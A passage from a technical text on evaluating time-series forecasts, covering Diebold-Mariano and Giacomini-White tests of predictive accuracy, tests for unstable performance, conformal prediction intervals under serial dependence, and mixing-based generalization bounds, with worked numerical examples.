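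| Long memory | Rolling origin without a gap | How much the average loss varies between long periods |
| Fitting the forecaster is very expensive | Single holdout with a long test period | Whether the test period was typical |

If the evaluator uses the scheme to choose among many forecasters, the winner's estimated error will be too low, because the choice depends partly on luck with the test dates. Suppose 50 forecasters are equally good and their estimated errors vary independently around the true value with standard deviation s. The lowest estimate will then be about 2.2s below the true error on average. Real forecasters make similar mistakes on the same dates, so the bias is usually smaller, but it does not disappear. To avoid it, the evaluator can set aside a final stretch of the record, choose the winner without it, and then use it once to estimate the winner's error.

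## Testing whether one forecaster is more accurate than another

The forecaster with the lower average loss on the test dates may only have been lucky. To judge this, an evaluator compares the two forecasters date by date, using the loss differential

d_t = L(e_(1,t)) - L(e_(2,t)),

where e_(1,t) and e_(2,t) are their errors at date t and L is the loss, such as squared error. A positive d_t means that forecaster 2 did better at that date. If the true mean of d_t is zero, the two forecasters are equally accurate on average.

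### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test of this hypothesis in 1995. Suppose there are T differentials with average d̄. The variance of d̄ is approximately ω²/T, where ω² is the long-run variance of the differential. If a central limit theorem applies and the true mean is zero, d̄ divided by its standard error ω/√T is approximately standard normal. Putting an estimate ω̂ in place of ω gives the Diebold-Mariano statistic,

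DM = √T d̄/ω̂.

A test statistic beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level. The test allows forecast errors to be non-normal, serially correlated and correlated between the two forecasters. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) states the assumptions on d_t as covariance (or weak) stationarity and short memory.

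Suppose 200 one-step forecasts give an average differential of 0.16, in favour of forecaster 2. The differential has variance 1, and its correlation at gap k is 0.5^k. An evaluator who ignores the correlation gets a standard error of √(1/200) = 0.071, a t-value of 2.26 and a p-value of 0.02. Accounting for the correlation gives a long-run variance of (1 + 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 3, so the standard error is √(3/200) = 0.122, the t-value is 1.31 and the p-value is 0.19. The 200 differentials estimate the mean only as precisely as about 67 independent ones would, and the evidence that forecaster 2 is more accurate is weak.

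### The assumption concerns the differential

Only the loss differential has to be stationary, not the series or the individual losses. The table shows five pairs of forecasters judged by squared error. The noise is independent, with variance 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Series | Forecaster 1 predicts | Forecaster 2 predicts | Mean of d_t | Is d_t weakly stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Average of the last two values | Latest value | 0.25 | Yes |
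| Line with slope 0.1 plus noise | Latest value | The line itself | 1.01 | Yes |
| Random walk from zero | Always 0 | Latest value | t - 1 at date t | No, the mean grows |
| Noise around 0, standard deviation doubling halfway | Always 0.5 | Always 0 | 0.25 | No, the variance rises from 1 to 4 |
| Noise around 0.5 | Always 0 | Average of all n past values | 0.25 - 1/n | No, the mean rises towards 0.25 |

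In the first row, forecaster 2's error is the new noise e_(t+1), and forecaster 1's is e_(t+1) + e_t/2. The differential is e_(t+1)e_t + e_t²/4, which doesn't contain the level of the walk. In the last row, the series is strictly stationary but the differential is not, because one forecaster is still learning. Forecaster 1 is more accurate on average while n is below 4 and less accurate afterwards.

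The fourth row shows the mildest violation. The mean differential stays at 0.25, and the sample variance over the whole record still estimates the average variance, so the Diebold-Mariano test remains approximately valid in a long record. A changing mean is worse because the test then estimates an average over past dates, which may not apply to any future date.

### Estimating the long-run variance

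The evaluator has to estimate ω² from the same differentials. Diebold and Mariano suggested adding up the sample covariances to gap h - 1, where h is the forecast horizon:

ω̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 Σ γ̂(k), summing over k = 1, ..., h - 1.

They reasoned that an optimal forecast misses only the noise that arrives during the next h steps. The errors of optimal forecasts made h or more steps apart therefore have no noise in common. For one-step forecasts the rule uses no covariances, so in the example above it would give the wrong t-value of 2.26. An evaluator comparing two different forecasters can hardly assume that both are optimal. Harvey and colleagues add that spells of high and low volatility in the errors create further correlation in d_t, which requires more lags.

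The alternative is to include more gaps, with weights that decline as in the KPSS test. Even if the evaluator knew the covariances exactly, these weights would leave the estimate in the example somewhat too small:

| Gaps included | Estimate of ω² | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.26 |
| 1 to 4, declining weights | 2.23 | 1.52 |
| 1 to 10, declining weights | 2.64 | 1.39 |
| All, full weight | 3.00 | 1.31 |

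In practice, the sample covariances cannot all be used at full weight. The deviations d_t - d̄ always add up to zero, and squaring that sum shows that γ̂(0) plus twice the sum of the sample covariances at all other lags is also zero. An unweighted estimate that includes most of the lags will therefore be close to zero, and it can be negative, in which case the statistic is undefined.

With eight forecasts at horizon six, for instance, the rule includes five of the seven gaps. Because the full sum is zero, the estimate equals -2[γ̂(6) + γ̂(7)], which depends only on how far the first two and last two differentials are from the average. It is negative when these differentials tend to lie on the same side of the average. In simulations at this horizon, Harvey and colleagues got negative estimates more than 40 per cent of the time with eight forecasts, about 20 per cent with sixteen, and rarely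 with 64. Negative estimates have also occurred in published studies with samples of 18 and 24.

Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates of the long-run variance to be rare and proposed treating them as zero. The statistic then becomes infinite and the test automatically rejects equal accuracy, which produces many false rejections in small samples. Declining weights guarantee that the estimate is not negative. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, a newer test by Coroneo and Iacone worked best overall at horizons beyond one step. This test estimates the long-run variance from the slow cycles in the differential and adjusts the critical values to match.

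### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

Even a positive estimate tends to be too small, because measuring deviations from the sample average instead of the true mean makes them smaller. If the differentials are independent, the expected value of γ̂(0) is γ(0)(1 - 1/T), and that of γ̂(k) is -γ(0)(T - k)/T². Adding these up to gap h - 1 shows that the unweighted estimate averages

[T + 1 - 2h + h(h - 1)/T]/T

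times the true variance. In 1997 Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying the DM statistic by the square root of this factor and taking critical values from Student's t distribution with T - 1 degrees of freedom.

For 16 forecasts at horizon six, the square root is 0.66 and the 5 per cent critical value is 2.13, so the original statistic has to exceed about 3.25 instead of 1.96. For 200 one-step forecasts, the square root is 0.997, so the wrong t-value stays at 2.26. The correction compensates for a small sample but not for correlation that the evaluator left out of ω̂².

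### Comparing models or comparing fitted forecasters

Most forecasters have parameters estimated from data, so a test can compare either the models themselves or their fitted versions. Suppose the observations are independent with mean 0.1 and variance 1. Model A always predicts zero. Model B predicts a constant, estimated as the average of the last 20 observations.

With unlimited data, B would predict 0.1 and have an expected squared error of 1, compared with 1.01 for A. With 20 observations, estimation error raises B's expected squared error to 1.05, so A is better. Kenneth West's 1996 method compares the models at their limiting parameters, the values that the estimates approach as the data grow, and so favors B. That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know which model is closer to the truth, but A is the better choice for someone forecasting tomorrow with 20 observations.

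West's approach can also fail when one model contains the other. If the true mean is zero, B's limiting prediction is also zero, so the differential at the limiting parameters is zero at every date. Its long-run variance is then also zero, and the usual normal approximation fails. Later authors derived critical values for such cases. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, instead add a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the DM statistic.

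Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compare fitted forecasters. The object of their test is the whole forecasting method, including the estimation procedure and the length of the estimation window. They also change the null hypothesis to

E[d_(t+1) given everything known at t] = 0 at every date t.

Under the null hypothesis of equal conditional predictive ability, nobody can predict which forecaster will do better next time. The Diebold-Mariano null requires only that the difference in the forecasters' losses average zero.

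In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) require that the estimation window never exceed some fixed length, however many forecasts there are. Estimation error therefore never disappears, and the theory needs no special treatment for cases where one model contains the other. However, this requirement rules out expanding windows.

The one-step theorem replaces stationarity with the assumption that the data are alpha- or phi-mixing at a sufficient rate, so the distributions may change from date to date. For example, if alpha(n) falls faster than n^(-2), the differential needs finite moments of an order slightly above four. Under squared error, this means the forecast errors need finite moments of an order above eight. Data that mix more slowly need finite moments of a higher order. The mixing condition applies to the data as well as the differential, which rules out unit roots.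 For the random walk in the table above, an evaluator would have to define the data as the changes.

To run the test, the evaluator picks variables known at date t, such as a constant and the latest differential, and checks whether they predict d_(t+1). For one-step forecasts, the null hypothesis implies that the differentials are uncorrelated, so the evaluator does not need to estimate the long-run variance. One version of the test statistic is the number of forecasts times the uncentered R² from regressing d_(t+1) on these variables.

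This test gives a very different result for the first example. If the sample correlations match the true ones, R² is about 0.27 and the statistic is about 53, well above the 5 per cent critical value of 5.99. So the 200 forecasts do not establish which forecaster is better on average, but they show clearly that whoever is ahead today will probably be ahead tomorrow. Giacomini and White suggest using the fitted regression to choose the next forecaster. In this example, the regression is d_(t+1) = 0.08 + 0.5d_t, which favours forecaster 2 unless the latest differential is below -0.16.

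The test's result depends on the variables chosen. If one forecaster's advantage follows the business cycle and the evaluator tests only the latest differential, the test may miss it.

### Later criticism

McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, disputes Giacomini and White's claim, which Diebold repeated in 2015, that a test statistic for equal accuracy is approximately normal in large samples. He gives a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true but the statistic grows without limit.

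This can happen when a model is fitted once and never updated. Suppose model B estimates its constant from the first 20 observations and keeps that estimate, and the true mean is 0.224, whose square is 1/20. Averaged over all possible sets of 20 observations, models A and B both have an expected squared error of 1.05, so they are equally accurate. But each record contains only one estimate, which is either closer to the true mean than zero is or further away. The average differential therefore converges to a nonzero number, and the statistic grows like √T. A nominal 5 per cent test rejects the true hypothesis of equal accuracy in about 31 per cent of records with 100 forecasts and 73 per cent of those with 1,000. The problem is a lack of ergodicity, as with the thermometers in the first section.

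If the evaluator plans to use this frozen version of B, the test correctly finds that it differs from A. The result is misleading if someone applies it to the method behind B, which would give a different constant if fitted to other data.

Zhu and Timmermann (2020) show in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the conditional null hypothesis cannot hold when the forecasters estimate their parameters over a rolling window of fixed length. For many common processes, it fails even without estimation.

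Some algebra makes this plausible. For squared error and forecasts f_1 and f_2 of an outcome y,

d = (f_2 - f_1)(2y - f_1 - f_2).

The conditional mean of d is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the conditional mean of y lies halfway between them. Two fitted forecasts change whenever their parameter estimates change, and their midpoint would have to equal the true conditional mean every time. Giacomini and White used this fact to simulate data that satisfied their hypothesis. They built the forecasts first and then set each outcome to the midpoint plus noise, which is not how any real series is generated.

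If the hypothesis is false from the start, an evaluator learns little by rejecting it. The regression behind the test can still help predict which forecaster will do better, and the evaluator can check those predictions on later dates. The hypothesis of equal average accuracy can be true, but Zhu and Timmermann find that the Giacomini-White approach to testing it can have a false-alarm rate far from its nominal level. They propose an alternative.

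### When the advantage reverses

For example, 200 forecasts might have differentials with independent noise of variance 1 and a mean of +0.5 for the first 100 dates and -0.5 for the last 100. The overall average is about zero, so the DM statistic is also about zero and the evaluator finds no difference. Yet the t-value would be about 5 for the first half, when forecaster 2 was clearly better, and about -5 for the second half, when forecaster 2 was clearly worse.

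One forecaster's advantage over another can also vary widely over time, even when it is significant on average. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, forecast daily electricity prices in Singapore with machine-learning methods, and one-sided DM tests favour these methods at the 1 per cent level. But the gains are concentrated in particular conditions, such as rising or volatile markets, so a buyer in a calm market may benefit much less than the average gain suggests.

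*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) borrows measures from finance to describe such patterns. It treats a forecaster's gains over a benchmark as investment returns and divides their average by their standard deviation, as in the Sharpe ratio. Multiplying this ratio by √T gives the DM statistic for uncorrelated differentials. The paper also uses the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall in the total gain from an earlier peak. In the reversal example, forecaster 2's total gain rises to about 50 and then falls back to zero, so the drawdown is about 50 even though the average gain is zero. In the paper's comparison of US GDP forecasts one quarter ahead, several models had lower squared error than a survey of professional forecasters, but the professionals had far fewer severe failures.

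Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, turned the idea of local performance into a formal test. Their fluctuation test computes a DM-type statistic over a rolling window of m differentials,

F_t = (sum of d_j over the window)/(ω̂√m),

and follows it through the record. The null hypothesis is equal accuracy at every date. Because the test looks for the largest value over all windows, its critical value is higher than 1.96, about 2.8 when the window covers half the record. An R function by Krueger draws the path with its critical values and accepts windows from 10 to 90 per cent of the record. A short window dates a reversal more precisely but gives a noisier path.

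In the reversal example with m = 100, the statistic starts near 4.5, crosses zero and ends near -4.5. It starts below 5 because the change in mean raises the variance of the whole record to 1.25. The test rejects easily, provided the evaluator leaves covariances out of ω̂.

Allowing for serial correlation can undo this result, because a lasting change in the mean makes neighbouring differentials look correlated, much as a break can look like a unit root. With ten lags and declining weights, ω̂² is about 3.6 instead of 1.25, and the statistic peaks at only about 2.6, below the critical value. A larger reversal raises ω̂² further, so the peak can never go much above 3.1.

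Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend applying ordinary structural-break tests to the mean of the differential instead. This fits Rossi's advice to examine forecasting performance rather than test the models' parameters for breaks. None of these tests can be used to predict how long the most recently superior forecaster will remain more accurate.

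### Two studies from 2026

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. They trained their networks on data up to about September 2021 and tested them on the following 966 trading days. The benchmark, which repeats today's close, had a root mean squared error of 53.16 index points. For each of two kinds of network, they averaged ten networks and used the DM test with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction to compare the average with the benchmark.

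| Forecaster | Root mean squared error | Mean differential (squared points) | DM statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM networks | 53.90 | +79.5 | +1.35 | 0.178 |
| Simple recurrent networks | 53.71 | +58.5 | +1.15 | 0.250 |

Positive values favour the benchmark, but neither difference is significant. Sitaula and Opitz do not report checking whether the differential is stationary, or say how they estimated its variance. Stationarity is doubtful because the index rose from about 4,500 to over 6,000 during the test, so an error of 1 per cent produced a squared error about 1.8 times as large at the end as at the start. Using squared percentage errors would have removed this effect, and a plot of the cumulative differential would have shown whether a few volatile weeks decided the result.

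Their main conclusion probably still holds. The reported statistic for the LSTM networks implies a standard error of about 59 squared points. The 95 per cent interval for the differential runs from -36 to +195, so at best these networks beat the benchmark by about 0.3 index points. If the true long-run variance were three times as large, the best case would still be an improvement of only about 1.1 points, or 2 per cent. Sitaula and Opitz say the test set lacks the power to show any meaningful difference. That seems too pessimistic, because these intervals exclude a large improvement. But they trained the networks only once, so the result applies to those fitted versions and not to networks retrained every month.

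In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) compare four machine-learning methods with a Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from current inflation and unemployment. They made between 204 and 208 forecasts of US inflation at each of three horizons, using only figures published by each forecast date. At six months, gradient boosting had a root mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 1.40 for the Phillips curve. Despite this large gap, the p-value for the difference was 0.097. This was the lowest of twelve comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.10 in that many.

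Agyekum and Obese plot errors over rolling 24-month windows at the three-month horizon. Errors jump for all four models shown from 2021, when inflation surged, and the lines for a random forest and a "no change" forecast cross repeatedly. The plot is good evidence that performance varied over time. But Agyekum and Obese do not test whether the differentials are stationary, and Giacomini and White's theory does not cover their expanding estimation window.

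One of their other comparisons, between two versions of the same method at the twelve-month horizon, gave a DM statistic of about 394,000, which they rightly set aside. They suggest that the two versions made nearly identical errors, so the differential had almost no variance. This is doubtful, because the mean squared errors differ by about 0.035, and the differential would have had to stay near that value at every date. More likely, the variance estimate came out negative, which is possible because their formula adds eleven covariances without declining weights, and their code replaced it with a preset minimum.

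## Prediction intervals when observations are dependent

Someone deciding how much reserve power to buy needs a range that will contain tomorrow's demand with, say, 90 per cent probability. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, builds such a range from a forecaster's past errors. It works with any forecaster, including a neural network, and needs no model of the series. However, its original guarantee requires exchangeability, which time series generally lack.

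### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version uses two separate stretches of data:

1. Fit the forecaster on the first stretch and freeze it.
2. Forecast every date in the second stretch, called the calibration set, and record the n absolute errors.
3. Choose a target miss rate a, and find the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 - a) rounded up.
4. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

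Suppose the nine calibration errors, in megawatts, are 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 17 and 25, and the target coverage is 80 per cent. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 17. If the forecast for tomorrow is 500, the interval runs from 483 to 517.

To prove the coverage, we rank tomorrow's error together with the other nine. If the ten errors are exchangeable and have no ties, tomorrow's is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains. It is at most 17 exactly when its rank is 8 or lower, which has probability 8/10. The coverage holds even if the forecaster is inaccurate, but the intervals are wider.

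The 80 per cent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that might have occurred. With nine independent errors, the coverage for one calibration set varies around 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 1,000 errors and a 90 per cent target, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

### What serial dependence changes

In a dependent series, tomorrow's error is no longer equally likely to have every rank, even if the series is stationary. Take three consecutive signed errors from a Gaussian autoregression with coefficient φ, and use the larger of the first two as an upper limit for the third. Under exchangeability, the third would exceed this limit with probability 1/3. In the autoregression the probability is

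1/4 + arcsin(√(1 + φ)/2)/(2π),

which is 0.367 at φ = 0.8. The limit therefore holds 63.3 per cent of the time instead of 66.7. The first and last values of a short stretch are more often its extremes than the middle one is, and the date being forecast always comes last. Stationarity does not prevent this.

### The switch coefficient

Split conformal prediction often comes close to its target coverage on time series, despite the dependence between observations. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why by measuring how much the joint distribution changes when two distant pieces of a series switch places.

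Take ten errors, the last of which is tomorrow's, and leave out five. Compare these two lists:

(S1, S2, S8, S9, S10) and (S9, S10, S1, S2, S3).

The first list ends with tomorrow's error and the second with a calibration error, S3. If both lists have the same distribution, S3 behaves like tomorrow's error, as it would under exchangeability.

In general, each list leaves out τ of the n + 1 errors. The first list joins the first n + 1 - τ - k errors to the last k, and the second joins the last n + 1 - τ - k to the first k. The switch coefficient Ψ_(k,τ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. (When k is too large for two pieces, both lists are runs of consecutive errors, which have the same distribution under stationarity.) Ψ̄_τ is the average of Ψ_(k,τ) over k = 1, ..., n + 1.

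In a stationary series, matching pieces of the two lists have the same distribution, so the lists can differ only in how their two pieces depend on each other. If distant pieces are nearly independent, the lists are nearly the same. Barber and Pananjady prove that Ψ_(k,τ) is at most 2 beta(τ + 1). (They write beta(τ) because they count the omitted values instead of the steps.) For a frozen forecaster that uses no past values and was trained on separate data, the lost coverage is at most

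min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄_τ] ≤ min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2 beta(τ + 1)].

The first term accounts for leaving out τ errors in the proof, which changes the chosen quantile only slightly. The evaluator still uses all n errors.

Suppose dependence fades as in the two-state machine that switches with probability 0.1, so that beta(n) = 0.8^n/2. With 1,000 calibration errors, the best choice is τ = 23, and coverage falls below its target by at most 2.8 percentage points, so an interval with a 90 per cent target covers at least 87.2 per cent of the time. With 10,000 errors, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points.

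Barber and Pananjady also simulated a case in which the forecaster knows the true regression function and the noise is a moving average, the sum of the latest t + 1 independent normal draws. They ran a million trials for each setting, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Coverage met the target when the noise was independent (t = 0) and otherwise fell short by an amount roughly proportional to t/n. The bound explains this pattern, because errors more than t steps apart share no draws and are therefore independent. Setting τ = t leaves only the first term of the bound, t/(n + 1), which is about 1 percentage point for t = 10 and n = 1,000.

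An earlier bound is much looser. In *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) cut the calibration set into blocks and showed that the share of errors below a given threshold is close to the true probability of such an error. According to Barber and Pananjady, this gives a coverage loss of order √(mixing time/n), where the mixing time is roughly the number of steps before dependence becomes negligible. For a mixing time of 10 and n = 1,000, the loss is 10 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

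The two results partly answer different questions. A calibration set can make the interval too wide or too narrow, and these errors largely cancel in the average that Barber and Pananjady study. Oliveira and colleagues also bound, with high probability, the share of outcomes covered in one test period. The square root in their result is natural for this bound because that share varies by order 1/√n even with independent data.

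The newer bound cannot be improved by much. Barber and Pananjady construct stationary series for which coverage falls short of the target by at least (1 - a)/4 times the bound, or 22.5 per cent of it when the target is 90 per cent. If there are no ties, a similar bound limits how far coverage can exceed the target.

### Forecasters with memory

Most time-series forecasters use past values as inputs, which makes their errors dependent even when the data are not. If the observations are independent and the forecaster repeats the latest one, for example, its errors are differenced white noise, which is serially correlated. For a forecaster that uses the last L observations, the bound becomes

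min over τ of [(τ + L)/(n - L + 1) + 2 beta(τ + 1)].

With L = 24 and n = 1,000, memory alone adds about 2.5 percentage points to the bound. A recurrent network that carries information forward from its whole past has no finite L, so the result does not cover it directly.

Training can also create dependence. If the calibration set starts the day after the training data end, the first few calibration errors may be unusually small because those days resemble the last training days. Barber and Pananjady leave out the first τ* calibration errors in their proof, which adds about aτ*/n and another beta-mixing term to the bound. The evaluator does not have to discard these errors in practice.

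All the bounds in terms of beta(n) assume stationarity, and mixing is not a substitute for it. Suppose the errors are independent normal draws whose standard deviation doubles just after calibration. Because they are independent, they are trivially mixing, but an interval designed to cover 90 per cent of outcomes will cover 59 per cent after the change.

### Using all the data: leave-a-window-out

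Holding out a calibration set leaves less data for training, which tends to make forecasts worse and intervals wider. The jackknife avoids this by fitting the forecasting model to all the data and placing an interval around its forecast using a quantile of the n leave-one-out cross-validation errors.

In a time series, these errors can be too small because the fitting data include dates just after the one left out, as they do under a random split. Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Leave a Window Out* by also leaving out the next τ dates. Unlike the h-block scheme, their method keeps the dates just before the one left out, because those are available in a real forecast.

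The experiments used series of 200 vectors, each the sum of two neighbouring noise vectors, and the task was to predict the next vector. With 50 dimensions, a 90 per cent coverage target and τ = 5, leave-a-window-out came close to the target for all five forecasters. The jackknife fell short of it for several, including ridge regression and nearest neighbours. Split conformal prediction also had good coverage, but its prediction regions were considerably larger.

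Using real data, Jiang and colleagues predicted solar power output and road traffic from the latest 24 values, with τ = 20. The jackknife failed most badly on the solar data with nearest neighbours, where leave-a-window-out coverage was again close to 90 per cent. They used the same τ for every forecaster without tuning it, which makes the comparison more convincing.

The theory gives much weaker support at these sample sizes. It requires a training method that ignores the order of its rows and whose forecast rarely changes much when a random block of training data is missing. For a forecaster that averages the 10 nearest neighbours, removing six dates changes the forecast with probability at most 60/n. In the simulated series, the bound on lost coverage is then

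2√(60/n) + 6/n,

which exceeds 1 at n = 200 and so guarantees nothing. It falls to 5 percentage points only at about n = 96,000. Split conformal prediction with 100 calibration errors on the same series loses at most 2.2 points by Barber and Pananjady's bound. Leave-a-window-out is attractive when data are scarce, but the evidence for it there comes from experiments.

### When is low coverage a warning?

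Suppose an interval with a 90 per cent target covers only 85 per cent of the next 500 outcomes. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, work out how large a shortfall chance alone could produce. For n calibration errors and m test dates, the standard error of the covered share is approximately

σ√(1/n + 1/m),

where σ² is the long-run variance of an indicator that equals 1 when the outcome is covered and 0 otherwise. With independent errors, σ² = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If n = m = 500, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points and the shortfall is 2.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a problem. If dependence makes the long-run variance four times as large, the shortfall is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

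Zhai and colleagues estimate σ by splitting the calibration set into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them. Their theory uses Wu's physical dependence measure instead of mixing, so it also covers series like Andrews's autoregression. Long memory requires a separate treatment. For Gaussian linear errors whose weights fall like j^(-0.6), the fluctuations in coverage shrink only like n^(-0.2), so halving them takes 32 times as much data. These fluctuations are not normally distributed, even in very long records.

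### Giving recent errors more weight

If the distribution drifts, old errors may no longer describe the next one. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give each past error a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1 and add an infinite error with weight 1 to represent the unknown new one. They then divide all the weights by their total and take a weighted quantile of the errors. If the latest error has weight 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on, the latest 69 errors carry about half the total weight.

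For independent observations, the loss in coverage is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between each past distribution and the new one. Suppose this distance grows by at most 0.0001 per step into the past. Equal weights on 5,000 errors then give a bound of 50 percentage points, while weights that shrink by a factor of ρ = 0.99 per step into the past give 2 × 0.0001/(1 - ρ), or 2 points. With the same decaying weights, the bound after an abrupt break k steps ago is ρ^k, which is 37 points for k = 100 and 5 points for k = 300.

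With faster decay, the intervals adapt sooner but rest on a smaller effective sample of errors. The infinite error carries at least 1 - ρ of the total weight, so for a 90 per cent target, any ρ below 0.9 makes every interval infinite.

Barber and colleagues tested weighting on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, using prices and demand to predict how much power flowed between New South Wales and Victoria. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage with full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate outcome and needs no separate calibration set.

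| Method | Coverage | Average width | Coverage after shuffling the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Recent errors weighted more | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Recent data also weighted more in fitting | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

Shuffling makes the data exchangeable, and intervals computed with equal weights then reach the target coverage. In the original order, their coverage fell below the target for a long stretch in the middle of the record, when the power flow was noisier. Giving recent data more weight in the model fit, as well as in the interval calculation, made the intervals narrower than the unweighted ones, probably because the forecasts improved.

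This method is designed for drift rather than strong serial dependence. The general bound compares the joint distribution of the errors before and after tomorrow's error is swapped with a single past one. Barber and Pananjady point out that in a strongly dependent series, this swap can change that distribution a great deal even without drift.

### Adaptive conformal inference

If the distribution can change in any way at all, no useful guarantee for the next date is possible, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains. A method can instead aim for the right coverage on average over time. Gibbs and Candès do this by adjusting the target after each outcome. At date t, the interval uses the 1 - a_t quantile of past errors, and then

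a_(t+1) = a_t + η(a - miss_t),

where a is the desired miss rate, η is the step size, and miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if not. With a = a_1 = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss on the first date lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.091, which makes the next interval wider. A covered outcome raises it by 0.001.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T dates, the total change in the level is η times the difference between aT and the number of misses. The level also cannot go below -η or above 1 + η. Once it is negative the interval is infinite, so the next outcome cannot be a miss and the level rises. Above 1 the interval is empty and the level falls. Therefore

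|share of misses - a| ≤ [max(a_1, 1 - a_1) + η]/(ηT).

With these settings the right-hand side is 91/T. After 1,000 dates the share of misses is within about 0.09 of the target, so it could be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent. After 10,000 dates it is within about 0.009. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, without assuming stationarity or mixing.

Gibbs and Candès applied the method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a GARCH model refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days and η = 0.005. They plotted four stocks for which fixed-level intervals clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these stocks, the adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than it would have if each day's interval had missed independently with probability 0.1.

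That result depended on dividing each error by the predicted volatility. Without this scaling, coverage swung much further from 90 per cent. A nearly stationary error measure is therefore still useful, even though the long-run guarantee does not require one.

### What a long-run average can hide

If a method's intervals cover 900 outcomes in a row and then miss the next 100, their average coverage is 90 per cent. Those 100 misses might all come in one crisis, when the intervals matter most.

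Useless intervals can also meet the coverage target. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline called the "Trivial Predictor", which ignores the data and issues infinite and empty intervals in a fixed cycle. For a 90 per cent target, nine infinite intervals and one empty one in every ten dates give exactly the right coverage. The adaptive method can produce infinite intervals too. With the settings above, this happens after twelve misses in a row from the start, which push the level below zero.

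Holding average coverage close to its target can make intervals worse when the data are well behaved. Even if the errors are independent and their quantiles are known exactly, the adaptive level moves after every outcome, so with η = 0.01 the true coverage varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that enforcing long-run coverage unavoidably makes some intervals too wide or too narrow. Even if every interval had exactly 90 per cent coverage, the number of misses in a million dates would have a standard deviation of 300. The adaptive method with η = 0.01 always keeps that number within 91 of its target, so its intervals cannot all have exactly 90 per cent coverage.

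Gui and colleagues consider methods that keep average coverage over T dates within a constant times T^(-r) of the target for any sequence. If r is at most 1/2, such a method can also match split conformal prediction on independent data, where the coverage errors at individual dates add up to order √T. If r is larger, these errors must add up to at least order T^r for some distributions. The adaptive method with a fixed step size has r = 1. They achieve the best possible rate by using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when average coverage is about to move outside the allowed range. Shrinking the adaptive method's steps over time also reduces the errors, but by less. At r = 1/2, they still add up to order T^(3/4).

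An evaluator should report the widths of the intervals, how many were infinite, and coverage both overall and over rolling windows. If the target is 90 per cent and misses are independent, coverage over 500 dates has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so values between about 87 and 93 per cent are unremarkable. Serial dependence among the misses widens that range.

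## Mathematical bounds on future forecast error

A standard error is an approximation that becomes accurate as the record grows. A generalization bound is a guarantee for a record of fixed length. It typically states that, with probability at least 95 per cent,

expected future loss ≤ average past loss + penalty

for every forecaster in a class at once. The penalty grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks as the number of observations rises. The guarantee has to cover the whole class because people usually pick the forecaster that did best on the record, and a statement about one forecaster fixed in advance would not allow for that choice.

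The simplest case is one fixed forecaster with independent losses between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n losses is within

√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the expected loss with probability at least 1 - δ. For 10,000 losses and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.014.

### Yu's blocking argument

In 1994 Bin Yu showed how to carry such results over to stationary beta-mixing series, whose dependence across a gap of n steps, beta(n), shrinks to zero. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, trace the underlying idea to Bernstein in 1927. The argument has four steps:

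1. Cut the record into 2m consecutive blocks of length a, and number them.
2. Take only the odd-numbered blocks. Neighbouring ones have a whole even-numbered block between them, so the dependence between them is at most beta(a). Replace the blocks one at a time with independent copies. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most beta(a), so all of them together change it by less than m × beta(a).
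3. Apply an inequality for independent data to the m block averages.
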